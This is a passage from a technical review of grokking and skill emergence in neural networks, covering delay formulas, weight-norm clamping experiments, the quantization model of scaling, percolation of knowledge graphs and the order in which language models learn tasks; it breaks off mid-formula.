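A network can fit half of an arithmetic table by memorizing each entry, or by computing the answers with a method that also works for the missing half. Grokking occurs only if the network memorizes the entries first. In the preprint *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) timed the two processes separately. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of a modular division table, and then trained the same transformers on equally large tables of random answers, which a network can only memorize.

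The smaller models learned division faster than they could memorize random answers, and they generalized with no delay. Larger models did both faster, but the time to memorize fell more steeply with size. A delay began to appear in all ten seeds near, but not exactly at, the model size where the two times were equal.

The time to memorize depended mainly on f, the share of the model's storage capacity that the table fills:

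epochs to memorize ≈ 12.07 · e^(11.1f)

A table that fills half of a model's capacity takes about 3,100 epochs to memorize, and one that fills a tenth takes about 37. Some models with far more capacity than the table required still generalized without a delay, so spare capacity alone doesn't produce grokking.

Song and Ye fitted their curves on primes up to 139 and extrapolated to larger primes, which have larger tables. From the curves, they predicted that no size of model would grok consistently beyond a prime of about 168. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried had a delay in all ten seeds. This agrees with Power and colleagues' finding that the delay disappears when there is plenty of data. One weakness is that the measured time to generalize includes any memorizing the network does along the way, so it is not fully separate from the time to memorize.

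### What forms during the delay

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their transformer adds numbers modulo 113 after it has grokked. It represents the numbers as angles, which wrap around just as modular addition does:

1. For a frequency k, the network gives the number a the angle 2πka/113 and stores the angle's cosine and sine. It does the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. They use the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and its counterpart for the sine.
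3. Each possible answer c gets the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), added up over all the frequencies in use. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer.

The network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2. With frequency 1 alone, the two would score 1 and 0.998, which is too close for a confident answer.

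Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to define two progress measures, internal quantities that change steadily while the visible skill is flat. To compute the restricted loss, they removed everything except those frequencies from the network's output. This loss falls once the circuit works, even if memorized answers still dominate the full output. To compute the excluded loss, they removed only the five frequencies and tested the network on its training data. This loss rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit for answers it had memorized.

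The network memorized its training data by about epoch 1,400. During the plateau that followed, which lasted until about epoch 9,400, the restricted loss fell and the excluded loss rose. In the last phase, until about epoch 14,000, weight decay removed what remained of the memorized answers and the test loss dropped. The jump in accuracy therefore came after most of the circuit had formed. Nanda and colleagues identified the frequencies from the finished network, so they could not have calculated either measure during the run.

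### Why the change is slow

During most of the delay, the network contains two components that each give the right answers on the training data. The main explanations differ on what changes their relative strength.

*Omnigrok* attributes the shift to the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. A network that starts with large weights can fit its training data without shrinking them, but it generalizes only at a moderate norm. Weight decay slowly lowers the norm, in a time inversely proportional to the strength of the decay. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) instead compares the memorizing and generalizing circuits. The generalizing circuit gives equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it.

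A third explanation doesn't require the norm to fall. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking as the transition from lazy to rich training dynamics*, propose that the network starts in the kernel regime, where it fits the training data by recombining the features it started with, and only later learns features that suit the task. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Dichotomy of early and late phase implicit biases can provably induce grokking*, proved that certain networks leave the kernel regime abruptly when they start from large weights and train with a small weight decay. Their proof doesn't guarantee that the network then finds the best solution, so it doesn't prove that grokking occurs, as Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) point out in *To Grok Grokking*.

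A model with only two weights, u and v, can produce a long delay. Suppose the training examples depend only on u, whose correct value is 1, while the test examples also depend on v, whose correct value is 0. The weights start at u = 0 and v = 1, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.001. The gradient removes 10% of u's error at each step, so the model fits its training data to within 1% in 44 steps. Only weight decay acts on v, shrinking it by 0.01% per step, so v takes about 46,000 steps to fall to 0.01.

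In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, a peer-reviewed NeurIPS paper, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved a general version of this for very small weight decay λ. The network first trains almost as if there were no weight decay, until the training loss stops falling. Then, on a timescale of order 1/λ, it drifts among solutions that fit the training data equally well, always in the direction that reduces the norm fastest. They did not prove that this drift improves test performance. If the correct value of v were 1, for example, weight decay would ruin a good solution. The proof also excludes classification tasks in which the network can separate the classes perfectly, which include most modular arithmetic experiments.

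Xu and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the peer-reviewed conference ICML, proved the whole sequence for linear regression with weight decay: an early fit, a long period of poor generalization, and good generalization in the end. With n examples, m weights, learning rate η, starting weights of variance ν² and normally distributed inputs, the test error stays above a threshold ε for at least

ln[(m − n)ν² / (8mε)] / (2.02ηλ) steps

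Their bound on the time to fit the training data doesn't depend on the weight decay λ, so reducing λ can make the delay as long as desired. In their standard experiment, with n = 100, m = 1,000, η = 1, ν² = 1, λ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01, the model fits its training data within about 1,500 steps but generalizes only after at least 12,000. The times they measured changed with each setting as the bounds predict.

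In that experiment, however, a model with all its weights at zero would have a test error of about 0.001, well below the threshold. The delay is therefore only the time the random starting weights take to shrink. Nanda's transformer has to build a circuit during its delay, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

### A formula for the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, proposed a formula for transformers. The paper is an unreviewed preprint from a company in Hanoi and the Banking Academy of Vietnam. It gives the number of steps between memorizing and generalizing as

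delay = Θ( (1/ηλ) · ln(squared norm at memorization / squared norm after grokking) )

Θ means the delay lies between two fixed multiples of the expression, but the theorem does not specify those multiples. For AdamW, the version of Adam used in most grokking experiments, the norm can shrink faster than ηλ implies.

For addition modulo 97, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the squared norm averaged 4,297 at memorization and 307 after grokking. If weight decay acted alone, each weight would shrink by 0.1% per step and the squared norm by about 0.2%. It would then take ln(4,297/307)/0.002, or about 1,320 steps, to fall that far. Setting the constant to one in the formula gives 2,640 steps, and the theorem is compatible with both. The measured delay was 950. The same calculation for the smallest and largest moduli tested gives:

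| Modulus | Time under pure decay (steps) | Measured delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 1,680 | 2,086 |
| 97 | 1,320 | 950 |
| 127 | 1,010 | 585 |

Truong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and measured delays in 49 such runs. The pure-decay times are in the right order, but the measured averages vary about twice as much.

They trained 293 networks, and the delay did get longer when they reduced the learning rate or the weight decay, but the sizes of the increases support the formula less well. Reducing the learning rate to a twentieth made the time to generalize about 120 times as long. Reducing the weight decay to a tenth made it only six times as long, while the formula, using the measured norms, predicts about 8.5 times. No network with a weight decay of 0.01 grokked within 15,000 steps, but the formula predicts that grokking would take around 100,000.

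Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, varied the settings more widely, in 384 runs of small MLPs on modular addition and division. The time to generalize was roughly proportional to

(share of the table)^−2.04 · (weight decay)^−0.64 · (learning rate)^−0.50 · (width)^−0.27

Halving the weight decay lengthens the wait by 56%, and halving the learning rate lengthens it by 41%, but under the delay formula, either should double it. Part of the gap may arise because Kataria measured the total time from the start of training and excluded from this fit the 59 runs that hadn't generalized after 150,000 steps. Such runs were more common at weak weight decay, so excluding them probably makes the effect of weight decay look smaller than it is.

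The delay formula can also serve as a forecast. Once the network has memorized its data, one fits an exponential curve to the squared norm over the next 100 steps and puts the curve's rate and floor into the formula. In 60 runs at one setting, the forecasts were off by 34.6% on average, and 57 of them were too long. The delays themselves had a standard deviation of only about 19%. Someone who guessed the average delay of earlier runs every time would therefore have been off by roughly 15%. The formula could still be useful for settings nobody has tried, but this test didn't include any. (Another approach looks for oscillations early in training instead of tracking the norm.)

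The proof also assumes local linearity, meaning that near the memorized solution the network's output is a linear function of its weights. By the paper's estimate, this is guaranteed only for networks much wider than 2,000 units, and the transformer's width was 128. Truong and colleagues answer that the squared norm followed an exponential curve almost perfectly. That fit is evidence about how the weights shrink, but it doesn't test whether the output is linear in them. A model that is linear in its weights can only recombine fixed features, whereas Nanda's transformer formed new ones during the delay. The proof of the shortest possible delay also assumes that the norm can't shrink faster than some multiple of the weight-decay rate, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

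### Holding the norm fixed

A more direct test is to control the norm and measure the delay. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), a group that overlaps with the first, did this in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, another unreviewed preprint. They trained a small MLP on 40% of the table for addition modulo 59. When they did not control the norm, the network grokked at a norm of about 55, and this value hardly changed when they varied the training share between 30% and 65% of the table.

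They then repeated the runs from the same starting weights. After the network had memorized its data, they rescaled all the weights at every step so that the norm stayed at ρ times its natural value at grokking. (The abstract says that they held the norm fixed "throughout training", but the clamp began only after memorization.)

| ρ | Norm | Median steps to generalize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 |
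| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 |

The network grokked at all four norms, so grokking doesn't require one particular norm. The time to grok grew approximately as e^(7.5ρ), so raising the norm by 1% of its natural value lengthens the wait by about 8%. From ρ = 0.85 to 1.15, this formula gives a factor of 9.5, and the measured factor is 9.0. The abstract's factor of 19 is for the wider range from 0.85 to 1.30, where the formula would give 29, so growth slows at the top of the range. If the runs had stopped at 20,000 steps, the highest norm would have seemed to prevent grokking.

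Several controls support the conclusion that the norm itself causes the change. With the norm held at its natural value, grokking took about as long as in ordinary training, so the repeated rescaling does not cause the delay. Rescaling the weights once and then releasing them changed the time by at most about 15%, because the norm returned to its usual course. Holding the norm below its natural value sped up grokking no more than stronger weight decay would, but no weight decay setting reproduced the long delays seen when the norm was held above that value.

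The same exponent fitted four moduli between 41 and 71. At modulus 31, the network didn't grok in the time allowed when the norm was held at 0.85 of its natural value, so a norm can also be too low. A small attention model without normalization layers had an exponent of about 15, and its delay was 103 times as long at ρ = 1.15 as at ρ = 0.85.

Weight decay shrinks all the weight matrices by the same fraction, and the rescaling immediately reverses this. The clamped networks therefore grokked without any fall in the norm, and in effect without weight decay. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the delay is the time the norm needs to fall. The earlier preprint includes a theorem that a delay requires the norm to fall, but it covers only training without a clamp. The clamp results fit better with the idea that a large norm slows whatever reorganization leads to generalization.

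### Grokking when the norm rises

In other experiments, grokking occurred while the norm was rising. In their review, Truong, Doan and colleagues cite Golechha, who observed this on images of digits and on film reviews, even without weight decay. They also cite Minegishi and colleagues, who extracted a sparse subnetwork that generalized faster than a dense network with the same norm. Power and colleagues also used no weight decay in their division run.

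In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with other penalties. One favoured sparse weights, most of which are zero, and another favoured low-rank weight matrices, which act along only a few independent directions. Both could produce grokking, and the weight norm often grew as the network generalized. This fits the two-weight example, where the delay comes from a weak pressure that acts after the network has fitted the data. The pressure can favour any property of the correct solution, not only a small norm.

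In classification, a network's weights keep changing even without weight decay, because once all its answers are right, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. According to Boursier and colleagues, Lyu's group found that the transition comes much later and is less sharp without weight decay. Boursier and colleagues believe that grokking can't happen in regression tasks without weight decay, but Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by Levi and colleagues of grokking in linear regression without it.

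Rounding errors may explain why some networks fail to grok without weight decay. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so when the right answer's score is about 17 higher than every other score, the other answers' contributions to the softmax total are lost to rounding. The computed loss and its gradient are then exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse and, according to Xu and colleagues, blame it for the absence of grokking without regularization. On this account, weight decay helps partly by keeping the scores small enough for training to continue.

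Normalization layers also weaken the link between the norm and the delay. LayerNorm, a common type, rescales each token's vector to a standard size, so multiplying the weights before it by a constant has almost no effect on the output. In a transformer with LayerNorm, Truong, Doan and colleagues found that the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% with the share of the table. Only the norm of the last matrix, which turns the final vectors into scores, stayed nearly constant. Clamping any one group of weights at most roughly doubled the delay.

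The evidence that the weight norm is the main control on the delay is therefore strongest for modular arithmetic in networks without normalization, where the size of the weights sets the size of the output. It is weaker even for sparse parity, where Truong, Doan and colleagues reproduced the effect of clamping the norm at a high value just by reducing the weight decay. In the parity runs of the delay-law preprint, the networks generalized as soon as they fitted their training data, and the norm rose afterwards.

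### The critical training fraction

A network trained on too small a share of the table may never generalize, however long it trains. In the efficiency account of Varma and colleagues, this is because memorizing more examples takes larger weights, while the generalizing circuit needs the same weights whatever the size of the training set. If, for example, each memorized example adds 0.5 to the squared norm of the weights and the generalizing circuit has a squared norm of 1,000, weight decay favours memorizing below 2,000 examples and generalizing above. This switch between two solutions is a phase transition in the statistical sense, with the size of the weights as the complexity penalty.

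Varma and colleagues predicted two unusual effects from this account and found both. In ungrokking, a network that has already generalized continues training on fewer examples than the critical number, and its accuracy on unseen examples collapses. In semi-grokking, a network trained on close to the critical number of examples generalizes only partially. Ungrokking is particularly strong evidence because the network loses a generalizing circuit it already has, which difficulty in finding the circuit could not explain.

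The critical fraction is hard to measure because, just above it, the wait can exceed any practical training run. Kataria's smallest training set was 30% of the table. The fitted power law implies that reducing this to 25% would lengthen the wait by 45%, but the same reduction in Power and colleagues' permutation task made the wait five to eight times as long. The tasks differ, but a power law predicts a finite wait for every share of the table, so it can't be used to find a threshold below which grokking fails.

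Kataria also suggests a critical weight decay of about 1, below which the network keeps its memorized solution. The evidence for this is weak. In Kataria's own experiments, "fewer than 60%" of the runs with a weight decay of 0.1 grokked, which may still be more than half. All ten runs at that setting grokked in experiments by Truong, Truong and colleagues. Reducing weight decay to 0.1 therefore seems to slow grokking rather than prevent it.

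### Grokking in language models

It is less clear whether language models grok during pretraining. Xu and colleagues cite three studies that report grokking in large language models, but they also cite Jeffares and van der Schaar, who argue that it may appear only in very specific situations. In all the formulas, the delay starts at the moment of memorization, but pretraining repeats so little of its text that there may be no such moment. Most language models also have normalization layers, so their total weight norm would be a poor guide to the timing. To measure a delay, a researcher would have to find particular facts or patterns that the model memorized early, then determine when it began to handle new examples of the same kind.

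## Frequency in the data and critical amounts of data

Induction heads form only if the training text contains enough repetition. Other skills also depend on how often the data require them. When a model trains on each text only once, a skill needed in 1 of every 100 examples gets far more training per step than a skill needed in 1 of every 10,000. If the two skills are equally hard, the more common one should emerge first, and researchers can try to calculate how much sooner.

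### Many jumps and a smooth loss

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory on this idea. They wanted to explain why a language model's average loss falls smoothly, as a power law, while some abilities appear abruptly. They make three assumptions:

1. Prediction depends on many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or not.
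2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies follow a power law. The share of examples that require the k-th most common quantum, p_k, is proportional to k^−(α+1), for some positive α.

Suppose a network learns a quantum once its training set contains τ examples that use it. A training set of D examples contains about D·p_k examples of the k-th quantum, so the last one the network learns, number n, is the one for which D·p_n = τ. Inserting the power law gives

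n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1))

The network still makes errors on the quanta beyond n, whose combined frequency is proportional to n^−α. The loss above its floor therefore falls smoothly as a power law, D^(−α/(α+1)), even though the network learns each quantum in a jump. With α = 0.4, the network learns about 27 times as many quanta from a training set 100 times larger.

Suppose two equally hard skills each take 1,000 examples to learn. If one example in 1,000 uses the first skill and one in 100,000 uses the second, the first needs a training set of a million examples and the second needs 100 million. The ratio is 100 for any value of τ. For training on fresh data, Michaud and colleagues assume that the number of steps is also inversely proportional to frequency, so if the common skill emerges at step 2,000, the rare one emerges at step 200,000. A run that stopped at step 100,000 would not learn the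 rare skill.

They tested the theory on a dataset that mixed 500 versions of sparse parity. Each input contained 100 task bits and control bits that identified the version. The answer was the parity of three task bits, a different three for each version. With α = 0.4, the most common version made up about 35% of the examples and the hundredth about 0.05%. The loss on each version plateaued and then dropped, at different times for different versions. The average loss fell smoothly, because learning the hundredth version removes only about 0.05% of the initial loss. Each version also had a rough minimum training set size and network width, below which the network didn't learn it. The minimum widths were noisier, possibly because the starting weights influence which versions a small network learns.

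The assumption about training steps is less secure. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model accurately predicts how fast the loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which skills are learned one after another and the loss falls as fast with training steps as with model size. This would happen if each skill took about as long to learn as the one before. The hundredth skill would then emerge after 100 times as many steps as the first, whereas the inverse-frequency rule with α = 0.4 gives about 630 times as many. *Physics of Skill Learning* doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes real networks, but the difference shows how much the predicted timing depends on whether skills are learned in parallel or in sequence.

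### Predicting five skills from one

Michaud and colleagues assumed that each skill arrives in a jump. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived the shape and timing of the jumps for the same parity task. Their model has a ready-made function for each skill, which computes the right parity, and multiplies it by two adjustable weights, a and b. The model has learned the skill when ab reaches the target size S. The product follows the same S-shaped curve as in Saxe's linear networks:

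ab/S = 1 / (1 + (S/r − 1) · e^(−2ηpB²ST))

Here r is the starting value of ab, η is the learning rate, p is the skill's frequency, T is the number of steps, and B is a correction factor. Frequency appears only as a multiplier of time, so a skill that is 100 times rarer takes 100 times longer to begin and 100 times longer to get from 10% to 90%. On a logarithmic time axis, the curves for the two skills have the same shape.

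The correction is necessary because a real network has to discover which three bits matter. Nam and colleagues measured it on a two-layer network with a single skill and found B² = 1/22. In the same way, they estimated that the network needs about 800 examples and four hidden neurons to learn one skill. They then used these values to predict what would happen with five skills and α = 0.6. If all five start from the same r, their formulas imply:

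| Skill | Share of the data | Wait relative to the first skill | Training set containing 800 examples of it | Hidden neurons needed for this skill and all more common ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 1 | 1,350 | 4 |
| 2 | 20% | 3.0 | 4,090 | 8 |
| 3 | 10% | 5.8 | 7,830 | 12 |
| 4 | 6.4% | 9.2 | 12,400 | 16 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 13.1 | 17,700 | 20 |

In the time experiment, each skill of the real network began to rise at about the predicted moment but took longer than predicted to reach full strength, because several hidden neurons compute each parity together and some learn more slowly. In the data experiment, the network's jumps were sharper than the formula's. The formula predicts that a network with 400 of the 800 examples will have 29% of the skill. With very few examples, real networks learn less than the formula predicts. Nam and colleagues suspect that a network treats a handful of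 examples of a rare skill as noise in the common ones. Results varied most between runs in the experiment on network size, because some networks used their few neurons for a rarer skill before a more common one.

They also trained a transformer on five skills with α = 0.9. The time the k-th skill took to reach 5% of its full strength grew roughly as k^1.9, as the theory predicts, so the fifth skill took about 21 times as long as the first.

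These are good forecasts from a single calibration, but the task is unusually easy to forecast. The experimenters set the frequencies themselves, every skill is the parity of three bits, and no input requires two skills at once. If the skills differ in difficulty, frequency alone doesn't determine the order in which they emerge. Under the leap conjecture, a four-bit parity on 50-bit strings takes about 50 times as long to emerge as a three-bit parity, so it would need to be about 50 times as common to emerge at the same time. Skills can also depend on one another. Michaud and colleagues concede that a hierarchy of quanta might be more realistic than a list, and *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), a preprint, cites a method called Skill-It that uses such dependencies to choose the training mixture.

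### How strongly a concept changes the data

In Nam and colleagues' formula, the speed of learning depends on a skill's frequency multiplied by S, the size of the skill's effect on the output. A concept that appears in every example can therefore still be slow to learn if it has little effect on the output. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) studies this in image-generating diffusion models. The paper defines a concept's signal as how much an image changes when the concept changes. The signal for colour depends on the contrast between the red and the blue in the images, and the signal for size depends on the difference between large and small objects.

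They trained the models on 32-by-32-pixel images of large red, large blue and small red objects, with 2,048 images of each kind. They tested whether the models could generate small blue objects, a combination missing from the training data. With greater colour contrast, the models needed fewer training steps to get colour right in 80% of the test images, and a greater size difference had the same effect for size.

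Early in training, when asked for a small blue object, the models produced something close to a combination they had trained on. The object was blue but too large if colour had the stronger signal, and small but red if size did. Later, their outputs turned sharply towards the right combination. This turn came later when the two signals were more unequal.

Park and colleagues suspected that the model could already combine the two concepts at the turn, even though its images were still wrong. They tested this in five runs, using two methods. In one, they strengthened the part of the model's internal vectors that stood for "blue" or "small". In the other, called overprompting, they requested an exaggerated colour, such as a blue value of 0.7 instead of 0.6. With either method, all five runs produced small blue objects from about step 6,000. With ordinary prompts, some runs succeeded only after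 about 8,000 steps, and others never did during the experiment.

Neither method worked before the turn, which is evidence that they reveal an existing skill rather than create one. Park and colleagues also took the module that processes the prompt from a fully trained model and inserted it into earlier checkpoints. If the final model could follow ordinary prompts, so could the modified checkpoints, starting at about the step where the other methods began to work. After the turn, therefore, the model mostly had to learn how to connect the prompt to a skill it already had.

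The gap was much larger in a test on photographs of celebrities. The model had to generate women with hats, a combination withheld from training. It failed with ordinary prompts throughout two million training steps, but when the researchers altered its internal vectors, accuracy began to rise around step 500,000.

Incomplete labels also delay learning. When Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from some of the labels for red triangles, the model learned redness as part of being a triangle and took longer to generate blue ones. With half of these labels incomplete, overprompting worked after about 1,000 steps, but ordinary prompts still failed in three of the five runs after 2,000. The step at which ordinary prompts start working is therefore an upper limit on when the model acquired the skill. Park and colleagues caution that their concepts are simple and most of their data is artificial.

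### When separate facts connect

Some generalizations depend on many facts together. Suppose the training text says that a man walks, that a man is tall, and that a lawyer walks. A model could infer that a lawyer can be tall, because "lawyer" shares a property with "man". Lubana and colleagues represent such knowledge as a graph with entities on one side and properties on the other, where a line joins an entity to a property if the training text pairs them. The inference follows the path from "lawyer" to "walk" to "man" to "tall". If no path connects an entity to a property, the model has no basis for combining them.

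When the graph has few lines, it consists of many small clusters, and only a few new combinations have a path. As lines are added at random, a large cluster suddenly begins to form, which is called percolation. Let E be the number of entities, K the number of properties, and p the chance that a given entity and property are joined by a line. Each property has lines to about pE entities, and each of those has lines to about pK further properties. Each step from properties to entities and back therefore multiplies the number of properties reached by about p²EK. The cluster keeps growing if this factor exceeds one, so the threshold is p = 1/√(EK). With EK possible pairs, that is about √(EK) lines.

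For 900 entities and 400 properties, this gives √360,000 = 600 lines, or one possible pair in 600. With four times as many entities, it gives √1,440,000 = 1,200 lines, which is only twice as many. In the theory, the number of training steps before the model generalizes also doubles. These numbers describe how the threshold scales, but they don't give the exact number of sentences a model needs, because the theory doesn't include how often a model must train on a pair to learn it.

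Lubana and colleagues tested the theory by training a small GPT-style transformer on an artificial language, with new sentences at every step. The language had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes, such as people. Each entity was paired with 15% of the properties in its class. The model learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around step 1,000, it suddenly learned which subjects and objects go with which verbs. Its choice of descriptive properties for an entity remained poor until around step 10,000, when it began to improve much faster. It eventually got 30–35% of them right. According to Lubana and colleagues, memorized pairs could account for at most 20%, so the model must have been generalizing to pairs it had never trained on.

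They then changed the number of descriptive properties and kept the number of entities fixed. The last transition moved in proportion to √K, as the theory predicts, while the first two did not move. This is good evidence for the scaling, but not for the literal number of pairs at which percolation predicts the transition. The formula puts the threshold at about 4,000 pairs, and the language contains about 243,000, so a model that learned every pair immediately would cross the threshold after seeing less than 2% of them.

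The theory also doesn't predict when the model can use what it has learned. The point in training when the model began to put scrambled descriptive sentences back in order was proportional to K^1.5, so quadrupling the number of properties delayed it eightfold, not twofold. In an earlier version of the paper, Lubana and colleagues report that doubling the number of entities raised this exponent to nearly 2, while the exponent for choosing descriptive properties stayed at 0.5. They can't explain either exponent for reordering, but suspect that the model also has to learn a separate circuit for that task.

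### Critical numbers of examples

Statistical physicists studied thresholds in the amount of data long before language models existed. One of the simplest cases is a perceptron with discrete weights, which Györgyi analyzed in 1990. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the sum. Suppose a teacher perceptron has 1,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and a student perceptron has to learn them from the teacher's outputs on random inputs. Each output carries at most one bit of information, so the student needs at least 1,000 examples to determine all the weights.

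A simple count shows that about 1,450 examples are enough. For each possible number of wrong weights, the number of candidates with that many errors, times the chance that one of them answers every example correctly, gives the expected number of such candidates that fit all the data. Above roughly 1.45 examples per weight, this number is close to zero for every number of errors, so only the teacher's own weights remain. Even a candidate with one wrong weight gives the wrong answer to about 2% of random inputs. Its expected number of mistakes on 1,450 examples is 29, and its chance of making none is less than one in a trillion.

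Candidates that are almost right are therefore ruled out too, so the student jumps from a mediocre approximation of the teacher to a perfect copy. If the weights could take any value, a candidate could differ from the teacher by so little that it almost never gave a different answer, so the student could improve gradually.

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, found a threshold of this kind in an attention layer. The layer learns to imitate a target that combines the tokens of a sentence partly according to their position and partly according to their content. The solution with the lowest training loss attends by position when there are few training sentences, and by content when there are more than a critical number. This critical number grows in proportion to d, the dimension of each token's vector, and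 the change becomes perfectly sharp only when d and the number of training sentences are both infinitely large. Once the layer uses content, it outperforms a simpler linear model that can only use position.

This is a phase transition in the statistical sense. The calculation compares the best solutions for training sets of different sizes and doesn't follow one network over time, although ScienceBlog's *AI Language Models Learn Like Children, Then Flip a Switch* presents the transition as a change of strategy during training. Both solutions are minima of the loss, so a network could remain at the positional one even when there is enough data for the other to be better. The result doesn't give a threshold for ordinary text because the layer is much simpler than a real one. Its queries and keys share a single matrix, and its tokens are independent random vectors.

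### Frequency and data mixtures in language models

Researchers who study how children learn words measure when a word is learned by the age at which half of children produce it. Frequency, length, part of speech and concreteness all influence this age. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), Chang and Bergen extended the method to language models and found that frequency matters far more for the models than for children. This is consistent with the quantization model, in which networks learn more frequently used skills sooner, but it doesn't test whether the time to learn a word is inversely proportional to its frequency.

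Michaud and colleagues looked for their power law in Pythia models. If loss falls as model size to the power −α, the frequencies of the quanta should fall as their rank to the power −(α+1). They measured α = 0.083 on six models, after leaving out a seventh that didn't fit the curve, so the expected exponent was −1.08. To estimate the frequencies, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients. Many groups corresponded to a recognizable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell with rank, with an exponent of about −1.24. This is compatible with the expected value only because the method has an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

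They consider their riskiest assumption to be that everything a model learns comes in discrete units, or quanta. For most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes rather than one. This might be because several quanta contribute to predicting the same token, or because learning is gradual. Some of the apparent jumps could also be noise, since there was only one run at each size.

A developer can change a skill's frequency by changing the data mixture. If the developer cuts an encyclopedia's share of the training text from 10% to 1%, every fact that appears only there becomes ten times rarer. Under the inverse-frequency rule, the network then learns those facts ten times later, provided it still has room for them. In the quantization model, a network with N parameters can hold a number of quanta proportional to N, and it fills up with the most common ones. The rarest quantum it can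 hold then has a frequency proportional to N^−(α+1), and further training would not add a rarer one.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that the amount of knowledge a model acquires changes abruptly with both the mixing ratio and model size. The threshold frequency is related to model size by a power law, as expected from the capacity argument. With the α of 0.083 from the Pythia models, that argument implies that a model ten times larger can learn facts about twelve times rarer. A test run with a small model could therefore miss facts that the full-sized model would learn from the same mixture.

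## What is regular and what is random in the timing

The formulas for plateaus, attention patterns and rare skills give a single emergence time for each set-up. In practice, two runs that differ only in their random seed can learn a skill at different times, and sometimes one never learns it. Yet models that differ in size, data and even architecture seem to learn many things in a similar order.

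### A common order of skills

The broadest evidence for a common order comes from Liu and colleagues, who tracked how ten models performed on 91 simple tasks during training. The models had 410 million to 13 billion parameters and came from four families, OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia. All ten learned early to copy a string and to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They next learned to change letters to upper or lower case, then to produce word forms such as plurals, then to translate. They learned multi-step arithmetic and other hard tasks last, if at all.

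To compare two models, Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks for each by the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed 80%, then computed the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged .81 over the 45 pairs of models, ranging from .64, between the smallest Pythia model and the largest OLMo-2 model, to .93. Models with different starting weights could not agree this well if the order depended mainly on the seed. But each model was trained only once, so we can't tell from this study how much the order changes between runs of the same model.

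Part of the agreement may concern which tasks the models learn at all, rather than when they learn them, because the tasks that a model never masters tie for last place in its order. If both models failed to learn the same quarter of the tasks and learned the rest in unrelated orders, the rank correlation would still be about .57. If they failed to learn the same half, it would be about .86. Most of the models did fail to learn some tasks. On combinations that involve spelling a word backwards, accuracy usually stayed at zero throughout training.

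A relative threshold largely avoids this problem, because any task on which a model makes some progress gets a date. The agreement is then much weaker, as the paper's comparison of 36 pairs of models shows:

| Criterion for emergence | Mean correlation | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | .86 | .60 | .96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | .79 | .60 | .96 |
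| Half of the model's own best accuracy | .53 | .09 | .87 |
| 80% of the model's own best accuracy | .50 | .08 | .77 |

The common order is therefore weaker under relative thresholds but still present. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the relative rule, under which a weak model can "acquire" a task early without ever becoming competent at it. That objection is fair, but the absolute rule can overstate consistency by counting shared failures as agreement. The true consistency of the timing probably lies between the two sets of figures.

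### Composite tasks and their parts

Of the 91 tasks, 38 chain simpler ones together. Turning "run" into "RUNNING", for example, requires producing the "-ing" form and capitalizing it. If a model builds composite skills from their parts, a composite should not emerge before its parts. Liu and colleagues report 76 comparisons, twice the number of composite tasks, but do not explain why. In 54, the composite emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 it emerged before one part, and in three before both.

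If the order were random and there were no ties, a composite with two parts would come last a third of the time and first a third. The observed rates are far from that, at 71% for last and 4% for first, although the 71% includes composites that never emerged, which count as coming no earlier than their parts.

All three cases in which the composite came first involve picking out the first letter. This may be because the test makes the simple task harder. In the paper's examples, the simple task gives the model a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", while the composite tasks give it a single word. These cases are therefore weak evidence that a model learned a composite skill without its parts.

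### Predicting one learning curve from the others

Liu and colleagues also found that tasks a model handles in a similar way internally tend to have similar learning curves. To measure how a model handles a task, they used function vectors. They gave the model prompts containing worked examples of the task, kept the prompts it answered correctly, and averaged its internal vector at the last token before the answer. (For one model they used the outputs of selected attention heads instead.)

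They then removed one composite task at a time and predicted its accuracy at each point in training from the other tasks:

predicted accuracy = k · (K + λI)⁻¹ · y

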